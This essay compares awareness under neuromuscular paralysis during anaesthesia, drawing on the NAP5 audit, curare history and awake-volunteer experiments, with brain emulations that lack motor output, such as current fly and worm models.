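# Awareness under paralysis during anaesthesia as a model for brain emulations without motor output

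## Paralysed patients and emulations that cannot move

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a person can undergo surgery without being conscious of it. Anaesthetists usually combine drugs to produce it. They give a hypnotic to remove consciousness (such as propofol into a vein or sevoflurane vapour into the lungs), an opioid such as fentanyl for pain, and, for many operations, a neuromuscular blocker to paralyse the skeletal muscles. These drugs act in different places and wear off at different times. Occasionally a patient has plenty of the blocker but too little of the hypnotic, and lies awake on the table, able to hear, feel and be frightened but unable to show it. Doctors call consciousness during intended general anaesthesia accidental awareness. Awake paralysis is full or nearly full neuromuscular blockade in a conscious person.

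A brain emulation is a computer model meant to copy a particular brain's processing closely enough to reproduce its functions. Nobody has built one of a human brain, but researchers do run models of the entire fly brain, some of which have no body or a body that responds to only a handful of their neurons. Suppose a later, richer model had working sensation and emotion, and could feel. If it had no way to move or communicate, it might be in much the same position as the paralysed patient. Whether it would be depends on how the paralysis works in the patient and on exactly what the emulation lacks.

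### Paralysis without unconsciousness

A command to move travels from the brain down the spinal cord and out along a motor nerve as an electrical impulse. When the impulse reaches the nerve's tip, calcium flows in and the tip releases a chemical called acetylcholine into the gap between nerve and muscle, which is about 50 nanometres wide. The receptors on the muscle side are also channels. Two molecules of acetylcholine open one channel, sodium flows through it into the muscle fibre, and the fibre fires its own impulse and contracts. An enzyme clears the acetylcholine within milliseconds, leaving the junction ready for the next impulse.

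Most current blockers, such as rocuronium, fit the same receptor without opening it. The nerve keeps releasing acetylcholine, but the drug already occupies the receptors. An older drug, suxamethonium, opens the channels and holds them open, so after some brief twitching the muscle membrane cannot reset and fire again. Both kinds of drug stop the signal at the muscle, well outside the brain. Their molecules carry a permanent electrical charge, which keeps nearly all of them from passing from the blood into the brain. Sensory nerves still work, and so does the heart, which has different receptors. The diaphragm is skeletal muscle and stops, so a machine has to breathe for the patient.

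Hypnotics disrupt communication between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Odor (2026), in *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, compares their effect to a panel of dimmer switches, because perception, attention and self-awareness can fade separately. Neuromuscular blockers, he writes, do not affect consciousness but "block the window of observation" through which an anaesthetist judges it.

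A patient can end up with the blocker but not the hypnotic in several ways. The fullest record of these is NAP5, the fifth National Audit Project, published in 2014, which collected patients' reports of awareness from public hospitals across the United Kingdom and Ireland. The simplest way is a syringe swap, in which someone mistakenly gives the blocker to a patient who has had no anaesthetic. Cook and Pandit's *NAP5 Executive Summary and Recommendations* found that drug errors of this kind made up about a tenth of the reports. It attributes these errors to look-alike ampoules, distraction, hurry and badly organised operating lists.

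Paralysed patients can also become aware after being moved between rooms. British anaesthetists often put a patient to sleep in a side room and then wheel them into theatre. The injected hypnotic lasts only minutes, so if nobody turns on the anaesthetic vapour in theatre, the hypnotic wears off while the patient is still paralysed. Cook and Pandit call this interruption the "gap" and count it among the causes of awareness at induction, the opening phase of an anaesthetic. Half of all the reports came from this phase.

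Patients can also become aware at the end of an operation, if the team turns off the hypnotic before the muscles have recovered. Almost a fifth of the reports came from this phase, and nearly all of those patients felt the remaining paralysis. A nerve stimulator, which sends small pulses down a nerve so that the anaesthetist can see how strongly the muscle twitches, would have shown that the muscles had not recovered. The audit's panel judged that not using one caused or contributed to half of these cases. The panel could not identify a cause for a quarter of the cases that arose mid-operation, and Cook and Pandit consider resistance to the drugs a plausible explanation.

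Fewer than half of British general anaesthetics include a neuromuscular blocker, yet 93% of the reports of awareness concerned patients who had received one. A patient who is too lightly anaesthetised will usually move if they can, and the anaesthetist then gives more hypnotic. Paralysis prevents this correction, though the blocker itself does not wake the patient. Cook and Pandit even suggest thinking of the whole problem as "unintended awareness during neuromuscular blockade".

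### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a system, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

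The case for crediting an emulation with feelings rests on what happens inside it rather than on its behaviour, so it still applies when the emulation cannot act. However, the lack of motor output makes the emulation harder to check. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two ways to check a model. One is to compare its activity with recordings from the real brain, and the other is to put it in a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Only the first is possible without motor output.

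One definition of a "whole brain" model requires it to include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. A model could meet that threshold without any motor neurons, because they make up such a small share of the total. In one of the fly networks described below, which covers both brain and nerve cord, motor neurons are 805 of 155,858 cells, or about half a percent.

A partial emulation is a brain emulation that lacks some brain regions, body functions, inputs or outputs. An emulation without motor output is a partial emulation that has sensory and emotional processing but cannot move or communicate.

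### Which models have a body

Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* with and without simulated bodies. In OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulated neurons drive a simulated body but receive no feedback from it. BAAIWorm (2024), which has 136 neurons and 96 muscles, includes this feedback and crawls in realistic zigzags. A third model, trained on recordings from 284 worms, predicts neural activity and has no body. Some models of the larval zebrafish swim in response to moving scenery, while others reproduce only the activity of a particular circuit. For mice and humans, the survey's overview lists detailed simulations of pieces of cortex and human-scale simulations that test hardware capacity, and it doesn't describe either kind as having a body.

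Emulation of the fly has advanced fastest. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 simple spiking neurons, that predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming. The model had no body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how a company team that included Shiu connected it to a physics-simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead builds the fly's wiring diagram, its connectome, directly into the controller of a simulated body.

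Later in 2026, researchers ran networks that include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the leg motor neurons. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran 172,433 neurons in a simulated body and reported that their fly found 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, got a more modest result from two complete nervous systems, one female and one male. The wiring alone extended the proboscis in response to sugar and stiffened a leg when he pushed it, but it never produced six-legged walking or held the body up.

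Muñoz Arias also rebuilt the odour-finding fly. In the original, a hand-written rule slows the legs on the side with more odour, and the network sets the rule's strength through a single number. With the rule off, his fly reached 1.9 of 32 sources, the same as a random walk. With the number fixed, a network with shuffled wiring did about as well as the real one (22.9 sources against 23.5). His copy is not an exact replica, since it scored 22.8 against the original's 30.25, but most of the steering seems to have come from the rule. A simulated body that walks may therefore be weak evidence that the network behind it has working motor output.

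None of these models has the emotional processing that the comparison needs. Eon's team lists hunger, arousal, hormones and learning among the things its fly mostly lacks, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that most models in the field leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that shifts a brain between states. The fly models are still useful here because they show how an emulation can come to lack motor output in practice.

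### Four ways for output to go missing

The software sometimes discards the motor commands that a model computes. Because his networks could not make the simulated fly walk, Muñoz Arias moved its legs with an engineered walking controller driven by three types of descending neuron (the cells that run from brain to nerve cord). In those runs the fly walked, but its leg motor neurons had no effect on its legs.

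Sometimes an emulation sends motor commands and the body does not respond. This is the closest parallel to a neuromuscular blocker, and Muñoz Arias tested a very similar case. He turned off the simulated leg motors, then bent and straightened the joints. Sensors in the leg drove the motor neurons that would resist the push. In the male network, the extensor neurons' firing rate rose by 7.5 spikes a second when he bent the joint. The leg did not resist, and the sensors continued to register the movement he imposed. Other models show milder versions. In the model that Eon uses, a looming shape activates neurons that trigger escape, but the team has not yet given the body an escape movement to perform. Minnick and colleagues stimulated the neurons that make a real fly walk backward and saw leg motor neurons fire, but their rule for turning firing into steps only produces forward ones.

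An emulation may also be unable to move because nobody modelled its motor regions. Eon's fly, for example, has no nerve cord. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, existing maps of the brain's connections left out how the brain interacts with the rest of the body, so a model built from them lacks that information from the start. Paralysed surgical patients differ in this respect, because a neuromuscular blocker leaves every motor region running. The effect on an emulation depends heavily on which regions are missing. A human emulation with a motor cortex but no spinal cord would still form the command to lift an arm, while one without the motor cortex and its neighbouring regions might never try to.

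The last possibility is that the emulation produces motor output but nobody reads it. *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the announcement of Eon's fly in Human Progress, describes the earlier brain-only model as having "motor outputs with nowhere to go", though scientists did read the few outputs they were testing. Even with a body attached, Eon reads only a small selection of more than 1,000 descending neurons. For the emulation, if it experiences anything, an unread neuron that moves nothing is no different from a discarded command. But an emulation with a fully working virtual body would not be paralysed just because no human was watching it.

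Minnick and colleagues stimulated each region of their fly network in turn, with the network disconnected from the body. The motor groups evoked no activity in any other region, because they supply less than 0.1% of each one's input. Cutting off the motor groups would therefore leave everything upstream running as before until the expected sensory feedback from movement failed to arrive. A mammal's motor cortex sends many signals back to the rest of the brain, so this result should not be extended beyond the final motor neurons.

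### The match, part by part

| In the patient | In the emulation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The hypnotic fails and the brain stays awake | Sensory and emotional processing keeps running | Philosophers dispute whether this produces experience |
| The blocker stops the signal at the muscle | Software drops the command, or the body does not respond | No counterpart if nobody modelled the motor regions |
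| Skin, ears and lungs still send signals | A program feeds the emulated sensory neurons | The input may be sparse, or include no body |
| A ventilator does the breathing | A program supplies breathing signals, or nothing does | An emulation needs no air but may copy the circuits that demand it |
| The anaesthetist watches for movement | The developer watches a virtual body or a few neurons | The developer can record every variable |
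| The drug wears off and the patient can speak | Someone adds an output, or nobody does | The emulation's condition has no natural end |

The table is an inference from two literatures. Cook, Pandit and Odor write about patients. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their survey. Ethicists do discuss emulations that suffer. The philosopher Chomanski examines how emulated minds are vulnerable, and Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by a principle of analogy. But that principle compares an emulation with the animal it copies. Comparing an emulation with a patient under a blocker is a further step that needs its own support.

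### Three claims, and one condition on all of them

An emulation can be in the patient's position only if it can be conscious, and experts disagree about whether it can. A common argument that it can uses a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with digital parts that handle signals identically. The person's behaviour never changes, so they never report that their experience is fading, and it would be strange for it to fade without their noticing. Opponents reply that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet. According to integrated information theory, a prominent scientific theory of consciousness, experience depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, so an ordinary computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran.

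According to the bioethics site BioEdge, Sandberg advises people to assume that an emulation may have whatever mental life the original had, and to treat it accordingly. This advice doesn't settle whether emulations have a mental life. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he similarly says that if an emulated animal brain could suffer, people ought to avoid making it suffer where they can.

If emulations can be conscious, the comparison with paralysed patients could support three claims:

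1. Experience can survive the loss of output.
2. The loss of output can itself cause distress.
3. Observers will miss both.

The claim about survival has the most direct clinical support, and it fills a gap in the replacement argument. That argument assumes that the outputs stay the same throughout, but an emulation without motor output doesn't meet this condition. To cover such an emulation, the argument also needs the premise that cutting the outputs leaves experience in place. Awake paralysis is good evidence for this premise in human brains, but it is no evidence that the digital parts were conscious to begin with.

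Findings about patients' distress apply less easily to emulations. Cook and Pandit report that patients who felt paralysed were particularly likely to be distressed, but those patients were trying to move, could feel that nothing happened, and feared for their bodies on the operating table. An emulation whose commands reach an unresponsive body shares some of these conditions. An emulation that never forms a command may share none of them, but it could still suffer for other reasons, such as someone feeding it pain signals.

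The claim about observers depends least on any theory of consciousness, since it concerns what people infer from stillness. It is also where the two cases differ most, because a developer can log the state of every neuron in an emulation, which an anaesthetist cannot do for a patient's brain. The log helps only if someone checks it and knows which of 160,000 voltages would indicate distress.

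## Experience without movement in awake volunteers

The first neuromuscular blocker was curare, a plant extract that indigenous hunters in Central and South America use as a poison. An animal given enough curare goes limp and silent. For more than a century, some experimenters thought it dulled the mind as well as the muscles, and in the 1940s a few doctors relied on this belief when they operated. To test it, the anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues paralyse him while he was awake. Several groups of volunteers have since undergone similar experiments, and their reports are the most direct evidence that a person can still perceive when unable to move.

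### A drug that looked like an anaesthetic

In 1811 the English surgeon Benjamin Brodie put curare into wounds in guinea pigs. They stopped moving and then stopped breathing, but when he opened one animal's chest, its heart was still beating seventy times a minute. In a paper that appears in the Wood Library-Museum's *Curare*, Brodie concluded that the poison acts on the brain. He later paralysed a young cat and kept it alive by inflating its lungs. After forty minutes its pupils were reacting to light and tears had gathered at its eyelids, but it still wasn't moving, and Brodie described it as "insensible". He may have been right, since the cat had stopped breathing before he began inflating its lungs and could have been short of oxygen. But he had no good way to check, because the drug had disabled almost every muscle the cat could have used to show that it was awake.

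*Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, a history of the 1875 British inquiry into vivisection, describes a better test by the physiologist Claude Bernard. He shielded a frog's limb from the curare in the rest of its body and found that the limb still showed sensitivity when he pricked it. He also cited people who had survived curare poisoning and said they had stayed conscious while paralysed. Hoggan, a critic of the animal experiments, called curare a "sham anæsthetic".

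The answer was more or less available by 1875, but the question was still open when curare came into surgery in the 1940s. At first this posed little danger, because patients were already anaesthetised when they received the drug. Time's *Useful Poison*, a news report from that decade, describes how the Montreal anaesthetist Harold Griffith gave curare to patients whose muscles stayed tense under general anaesthesia. Other doctors were tempted to give less anaesthetic because curare could relax the muscles without deep anaesthesia. In *From Blue to Pink*, a Bristol anaesthetist recalls that surgeons could once get slack abdominal muscles only if someone gave the patient heavy doses of ether and chloroform. With curare, he writes, the anaesthesia "should be very light".

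Some doctors went further and paralysed patients with only a local anaesthetic, or none, because they believed curare would sedate them. According to *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, an account of Smith's experiment by the medical podcast Curious Clinicians, most doctors did not do this, but enough did to alarm Smith.

Others used little hypnotic because they thought paralysis reduced the need for it. The Liverpool technique, which goes back to Gray and Halton's *A Milestone in Anæsthesia?* (1946), combined deep paralysis with a small amount of anaesthetic. Pandit (2025) explains the theory in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*. Paralysis was supposed to reduce the signals that sensors in the muscles send to the brain about position and stretch, which should make the brain easier to keep asleep. Spinal anaesthesia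 seemed to support this idea, because patients who lose feeling in the lower body often become drowsy.

Brodie thought that the poison acted on the brain, whereas the Liverpool theory requires only that the muscles be still. The Liverpool theory is a mild version of the view that consciousness depends on signals between brain and body.

Pandit considers the Liverpool technique discredited and gives two reasons why anaesthetists gave it up. A neuromuscular blocker removes only a small part of what reaches the brain, and volunteers who try to move while fully paralysed become more aroused. Since NAP5, British guidance has been that if a patient moves during surgery, the anaesthetist should first deepen the anaesthetic or give more pain relief, and not just add more blocker.

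### Scott Smith's afternoon

On 10 January 1946, Smith's colleagues began to give him d-tubocurarine, a purified extract of curare, over 15 minutes. He was awake, and they had agreed that he would talk for as long as he could, then answer by contracting whatever muscles still worked. They also recorded his EEG.

Curious Clinicians follow the timed record that he published. He first felt slightly dizzy, with a kind of glow. By 2:20 he could not speak, though he could nod and twitch his fingers. When his colleagues asked if he needed a breathing tube, he signalled that he did not, and they gave him another dose. At 2:26 he could no longer breathe unaided, open his eyes or clear the secretions from his throat. He still answered questions correctly, and he felt pain when they tested his response to it. When they lifted his eyelids he saw double, because his eyes would not move.

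Over the next twenty minutes he lost his remaining ability to move. His colleagues put in the tube at 2:45 and at 2:51 gave him neostigmine, which counteracts curare. By six o'clock he felt weak but otherwise normal. He published the experiment with Brown, Toman and Goodman in 1947 as *The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine*.

Smith answered questions for most of that afternoon, which is very good evidence that he was conscious. Once his last muscles failed, he could no longer answer, and the evidence is mainly what he remembered. He remembered that the few seconds it took to insert the tube seemed "unusually long", and that he "would give anything to be able to take one deep breath". This happened after he had lost the ability to signal, so his awareness did not stop when he became unable to move.

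It is harder to establish how frightened Smith was. In an interview thirty years later, he described a feeling like drowning and panic so strong that he felt almost psychotic. Pandit, citing the 1947 paper, gives a milder account of breathlessness, choking and "uneasiness" as Smith came round. Smith may have played down his fear in a scientific journal, or his account may have grown more dramatic over three decades of retelling.

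The experiment had one subject, which is enough to refute the claim that curare makes people unconscious. It doesn't quite refute the Liverpool theory, because paralysis could make a brain slightly easier to anaesthetise without causing unconsciousness by itself. One subject also can't show how paralysis usually feels.

### The volunteers who followed

Several later teams paralysed volunteers to study breathing. In *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990) reported that completely paralysed subjects still felt air hunger, the distressing feeling of not getting enough air, when the researchers raised their carbon dioxide. This challenged the view of many physiologists that people feel breathless only when their breathing muscles contract, which they held because fully curarised subjects had tolerated long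 breath-holds.

Three members of that team, Topulos, Lansing and Banzett, followed it in 1993 with *The experience of complete neuromuscular blockade in awake humans*. Pandit cites this paper among the evidence that people find it distressing to try to move when their whole body is paralysed.

In the same year, Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993) described three fully conscious people whom they had totally paralysed with a rapid injection of atracurium, in *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*. A machine ventilated the subjects through a tube in the nose, with their blood oxygen at 98% or above. The researchers then let carbon dioxide rise and measured breathlessness on a ten-point scale. To place a sensation on such a scale, a subject has to attend to it and compare it with others, so these people had more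 than a dim awareness of discomfort.

The most vivid descriptions come from ten anaesthesia providers whom Schuller and colleagues paralysed for a study that they published in 2015. Each volunteer received suxamethonium and then rocuronium. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a blog post that surveys experiments of this kind, the researchers inflated a cuff on one arm before giving the drugs. The cuff kept the blocker out of the forearm, as Bernard had kept curare out of his frog's limb, and the volunteers answered questions with hand signals. (The study was meant to test EEG-based monitors, which sometimes gave readings typical of anaesthesia while the volunteers were signalling that they were awake.)

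Nine years later the team described the experience in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024). They observe that researchers had neglected the subjective side of paralysis, although doctors had used the drugs for more than 70 years. In the findings quoted in the blog post, the volunteers felt "a profound heaviness throughout the body" under suxamethonium, while paralysis under rocuronium was "indistinguishable from lying comfortably at rest". Anxiety was common all the same, and one volunteer said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die". Schuller and colleagues ask readers to imagine the same thing happening to a patient who has had no warning and doesn't know what is going on.

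### What distressed them, and what did not

The same study includes both an experience like lying comfortably at rest and a conviction of imminent death. The simplest way to reconcile the two is that stillness was not in itself unpleasant. People lie still every night without minding it, and a volunteer who isn't trying to move may notice little difference until something makes them want to swallow, breathe or sit up.

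The contrast between the two drugs should be interpreted cautiously because the volunteers always had suxamethonium first. When they received rocuronium, they had already been paralysed once and recovered. The brief twitching that suxamethonium causes may also have contributed to the heaviness. A study that gave the drugs in random order could separate these explanations.

Volunteers have repeatedly reported trouble with their throats and breathing. Smith described choking. In 1989 Pavlin, Holle and Schoene gave d-tubocurarine to six volunteers, themselves included, until their airways began to obstruct. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, the volunteers became anxious about the obstruction and about saliva they couldn't easily swallow. Their diaphragms still worked well and the carbon dioxide in their breath was normal, so a build-up of carbon dioxide can't explain the anxiety.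 More recently, Snoek and colleagues infused rocuronium only until healthy volunteers had symptoms such as double vision, and six dropped out because of panic or discomfort.

These dropouts are hard to reconcile with Pandit's view that distress grows with the extent of paralysis, and with his statement that partial paralysis causes volunteers little or no distress. He cites Schuller's volunteers to show that complete paralysis is distressing, but each of them had a working hand, and he thinks a working hand is what keeps a paralysed surgical patient calm. Perhaps a working hand helps only when the person has also had some anaesthetic, as surgical patients have. Pandit acknowledges that preparation may explain some of the differences between groups.

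These volunteers were anaesthesia providers who knew what the drug did and that it would wear off, and colleagues who could read their signals were standing by, but some were still afraid. It seems likely that their fear came less from false beliefs about the situation than from sensations that normally accompany suffocation. If so, telling an emulation that it has no lungs and cannot suffocate might not calm it while its emulated brain received or generated the same sensations.

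### Conscious without moving

Together, the experiments support the fairly strong conclusion that an adult human brain can remain conscious for at least some minutes while it cannot move any skeletal muscle. The ten volunteers with a free hand could report their experience as they had it, but they could still move that hand. Smith could not move at all for a short time, but he could report his experience only afterwards. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other, and it would take a peculiar theory to explain why consciousness should stop exactly when the last hand stops working and return with a false memory of the interval.

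This conclusion holds only for brains with working motor regions. Smith could still want and try to breathe, so the comparison applies at most to emulations that form motor commands.

### The objection that a mind needs a body

Some philosophers and scientists would dispute even this limited comparison. They think consciousness depends on a continuing exchange in which a creature acts, the world changes, and the creature senses the change. The anatomist Ray Guillery even held that consciousness arises from our movements. If any of these views is right, an emulation with no motor output may have no experience.

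Brain emulation researchers disagree about the body for more practical reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether an emulation should include the body and nervous system, only the brain, or only a region such as the cortex, and they call this a strictly empirical question. To give an emulation a body, researchers have to convert its neural activity into movement or speech, and convert light and sound into neural activity. They also have to supply the hormones and other signalling molecules that a brain receives from the rest of the body. Exchanging these signals then has to change the emulated brain over time as it would change a living one.

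These requirements concern how accurate the copy is. An emulated brain without hormones might be inaccurate and still feel something. But inaccuracy weakens the analogy with a patient, because the less the emulation's processing resembles a human brain's, the less anyone can infer about it from how humans respond to paralysis.

The paralysed volunteers are good evidence against the crudest form of the philosophical objection, that consciousness at any given moment requires movement at that moment. Smith felt the tube go in while he was paralysed. Banzett's subjects provide a narrower example, since they felt breathless with every breathing muscle blocked, although breathlessness had seemed to require bodily movement.

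Few defenders of embodiment claim that experience requires ongoing movement. The philosopher Alva Noë argues in *Action in Perception* (2004) that seeing and touching depend on practical knowledge of how sensations change as one moves. To see a cup as round is partly to grasp how it would look from the other side. Noë points out that paralysed people are not blind. His theory allows for this because a person can have the knowledge that perception requires without using it. The volunteers had been moving around for decades before they were given a blocker, so their experience doesn't refute Noë's view.

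Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson make another argument, based on the body's internal workings, in *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010). They say that a vat that kept a brain alive would have to nourish it, regulate its chemistry and respond to its activity from moment to moment, and would therefore amount to a substitute body. The volunteers are no counterexample to this either, since each of them had a body that regulated itself.

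### What the volunteers kept

A neuromuscular blocker leaves much more of the body working than it appears to. The volunteers' hearts kept beating, their guts kept contracting, and they could feel the sheet beneath them. Their ribs still moved when a machine inflated their lungs. Much information still travelled from body to brain, and some travelled from brain to body through the nerves that adjust the heart and gut.

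An emulation could lack all of this, and no volunteer has been in that position. It would be closer to the volunteers if its developers supplied simulated signals from a heart, a gut and skin. The nearest human cases in the anaesthetic literature are probably spinal and epidural anaesthesia, which block both sensation and movement in part of the body. Pandit notes that these patients are comfortable and somewhat sedated. This weakly suggests that a brain with less bodily input might become quieter rather than more distressed, but these patients still have a working face, heartbeat and upper body, and people can reassure them and hear them answer.

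The experiments were also short. Smith received his first dose of neostigmine six minutes after he was intubated, and he then recovered over a few hours. The experiments therefore don't rule out that consciousness slowly fades without action, though people with locked-in syndrome, who can often move little more than their eyes, remain conscious for years. An emulation might run without output for much longer than any volunteer was paralysed. It might also run faster than real time, going through months of emulated activity in an afternoon.

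### An adult copy and a brain that never had a body

The volunteers had moved all their lives before they were paralysed, and this affects which emulations they resemble. Suppose developers scan an adult's brain and run an accurate copy with no motor output. The copy would inherit connections shaped by decades of reaching, walking and talking. It would know how a cup feels in the hand, despite having no hand. If Noë is right that perception requires this kind of knowledge, the copy meets the requirement as well as a paralysed person does, provided that the knowledge consists in how the brain is organised. With realistic sensory input, the copy would resemble Smith about as closely as an emulation could for its first few minutes.

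Later effects would depend partly on whether the model could learn. With fixed connections, the emulation would not lose its inherited skills from disuse, but it also could not form lasting memories in the ordinary way. If the connections changed with activity, months without movement might alter the circuits the comparison relies on.

Developers could build a humanlike brain in software and never connect it to a body, real or simulated. Such a brain would never have reached for anything or learned which sensations follow from its own actions. It might still have some of the links between sensation and movement if the developers copied wiring that genes normally lay down before birth. The fly models without bodies differ from this case because researchers took their wiring from adult flies that had bodies and had presumably used them.

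The volunteers provide almost no evidence about such a system. All of them had become conscious in a body, so they cannot show whether it would be conscious without one. Even if an adult's brain needs a bodily history, the reasons may not apply to every possible brain. The volunteers' fear is an even poorer guide. Smith wanted one deep breath, but he already knew what one was like. A brain that had never breathed might have inherited the alarm without knowing what it was for, or it might not miss breathing at all.

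## What patients report, and why some stay calm

Scott Smith and the volunteers who followed him knew what the drug would do to them. Surgical patients who wake up paralysed have usually had no warning, yet about half of those in NAP5 were not distressed. The audit is the main source of evidence on how these patients differed from those who were distressed, but its numbers depend a good deal on its methods.

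### How NAP5 collected and graded its reports

The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project* describes how volunteer coordinators in the public hospitals looked out for patients who reported awareness for the first time between June 2012 and May 2013. A quarter of the accepted cases were at least a year old when the patient first mentioned them. To qualify, patients had to say that they had been aware when they expected to be unconscious. A complaint of pain or anxiety alone was not enough. Nobody questioned patients systematically, and 95% of the reports came from patients who raised the matter themselves.

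A panel then judged about 300 reports. At least four members read each one, and a group of 12 to 16 reviewed their verdict. The panel accepted 110 reports as certain or probable, mostly because the anaesthetic notes or other evidence supported the patient's account. It accepted another 31 as possible. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from these 141 cases. Drug errors are counted separately.

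The panel graded each patient's experience with the Michigan Awareness Classification Instrument, which George Mashour and colleagues published in 2010. Class 1 means that the patient only heard things, class 2 that they felt touch, class 3 that they felt pain, class 4 that they felt paralysed (unable to move, speak or breathe), and class 5 that they felt both paralysis and pain. The letter D marks distress at the time, so 4D is distressing paralysis without pain. The class depends on what patients felt, not on which drugs they received, so someone who had a full dose of a blocker but never tried to move can end up in class 1.

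The panel also scored later harm from 0 (none) to 4 (death). A score of 2 (moderate) covers anxiety about future treatment that may affect daily life, and 3 (severe) covers striking or long-lasting effects such as recurrent nightmares.

Panel members read a coordinator's account of the notes and of what colleagues remembered, without meeting the patients. The College concedes that this may have degraded psychological detail more than facts about drugs. The reports also came only from patients who chose to come forward. When researchers interview everyone after surgery, about a third of those who remember being awake mention pain or distress. The higher figure in NAP5 may mean that frightened patients are more likely to come forward, although some are probably too frightened to report what happened.

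### What the patients felt

In the same report's chapter on patients' experiences, Pandit, Wang and Andrade list what the 141 people described. The median number of things each person described was two.

| Experience | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Unable to move | 42% |
| Unable to communicate | 41% |
| Hearing noises or voices | 37% |
| Touch without pain | 21% |
| A tube going into the windpipe | 21% |
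| Pain | 18% |
| Suffocation or being unable to breathe | 11% |
| Moving, or being moved | 9% |
| Dreamlike experiences | 5% |
| Seeing something | 3% |

Patients most often complain of being unable to do two things, and an emulation without motor output could not do either of them. Pain is much less common, perhaps because anaesthetists give opioids separately and these keep working when the hypnotic fails. Another reason is that two-thirds of the episodes happened before or after the surgery.

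Overall, 51% of patients were distressed at the time, compared with 61% of those who felt paralysed and 77% (17 of 22) of those who felt both paralysis and pain. Among the distressed patients, 67% gave paralysis as the main reason, and another 6% put pain first and paralysis second. Difficulty breathing particularly troubled 15%, and only 11% complained of pain without mentioning paralysis.

The figures for pain are slightly inconsistent. If 18% of 141 patients felt pain, that is about 25 people, and 22 of them also felt paralysed. This leaves about three who felt pain without paralysis, whereas 11% of the distressed patients would be seven or eight. We can safely conclude that few people were distressed by pain alone.

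Patients' interpretations of the paralysis were often worse than the sensation itself. Four patients said they had feared they would die, and two thought they were already dead. One patient, who remembered the breathing tube and the start of surgery, had wanted to scream and described feeling imprisoned in their own body.

Another patient, who is harder to classify, felt no pain and did not report being paralysed, even when asked directly. They heard conversations and repeated them afterwards. They felt somebody lift their leg and draw along it with a pencil, which had really happened, and then felt an incision. Even so, they were severely distressed at "being alive only in the head", as if only their brain and ears worked, and said it "felt like being in a crypt". They later had a psychotic episode and developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

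This case would presumably be 2D on the Michigan scale, touch with distress, which is one of the milder-sounding classes. Yet of all the cases in the audit, it most resembles an emulation with hearing, a little touch and nothing else. It suggests that a mind might find such a state unbearable even without a failed attempt to move.

How much we can learn about emulations from this case depends on why the patient felt that way. Pandit and colleagues suggest several explanations for disembodied experiences. The patient may have been trying to make sense of paralysis, or may have mistaken an unfamiliar experience for a dream because they could not see where they were. A partly effective anaesthetic may also have uncoupled perception from the rest of the mind. If the drugs produced the feeling, we can learn little from it about an emulation, which would have no drugs in it. The patient's later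 psychosis makes the case harder to interpret, because the same vulnerability could explain both the feeling and the psychosis.

### Is there trauma without a blocker?

If paralysis is what frightens people, patients who wake without a blocker should be much less distressed. The usual evidence that they are is a Swedish study of 11,785 patients by Sandin and colleagues (2000). According to Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo's *Neuromuscular blocking drugs*, another chapter of the NAP5 report, four of those patients remembered being awake without a blocker, and none of the four had been anxious at the time or had psychological symptoms later. Of the 14 who remembered being awake with a blocker, 11 had pain, anxiety or later symptoms.

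The contrast is striking, but four people is a very small group, and the quoted result includes pain as a bad outcome for the paralysed patients but gives no information about pain in the others.

NAP5 adds 11 reports from patients who had received no blocker. Seven were vague and only possible cases of awareness. A child remembered a face mask for a few seconds and disliked it. An elderly patient, who had expected to be asleep, was upset to notice staff positioning their leg. Patients in this group also took far longer to report their experience, with a median delay of more than three years and a maximum of nearly 40.

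Of the remaining four cases, three were certain or probable and one was a drug error. None of these patients reported pain or paralysis. Later harm was scored as none in one patient, low in another, moderate in the third and severe in the fourth.

Those scores contradict Pandit, who wrote in a 2025 summary of NAP5 that psychological trauma after awareness "only occurs in patients administered NMBs" (neuromuscular blockers). He also co-wrote the chapter that reports a severe outcome in a patient who had not been given these drugs.

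In his defence, the moderate score probably belongs to a patient who received the local anaesthetic lidocaine instead of an antibiotic, collapsed, and remembered parts of the resuscitation, which would frighten anyone. He may also have had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in mind, and a "severe" score on the audit's scale is not that diagnosis. But one patient who was not paralysed still had a severe outcome and, as far as the panel could tell, really had been awake. He wrote that this never happens, when "rarely" would have been accurate.

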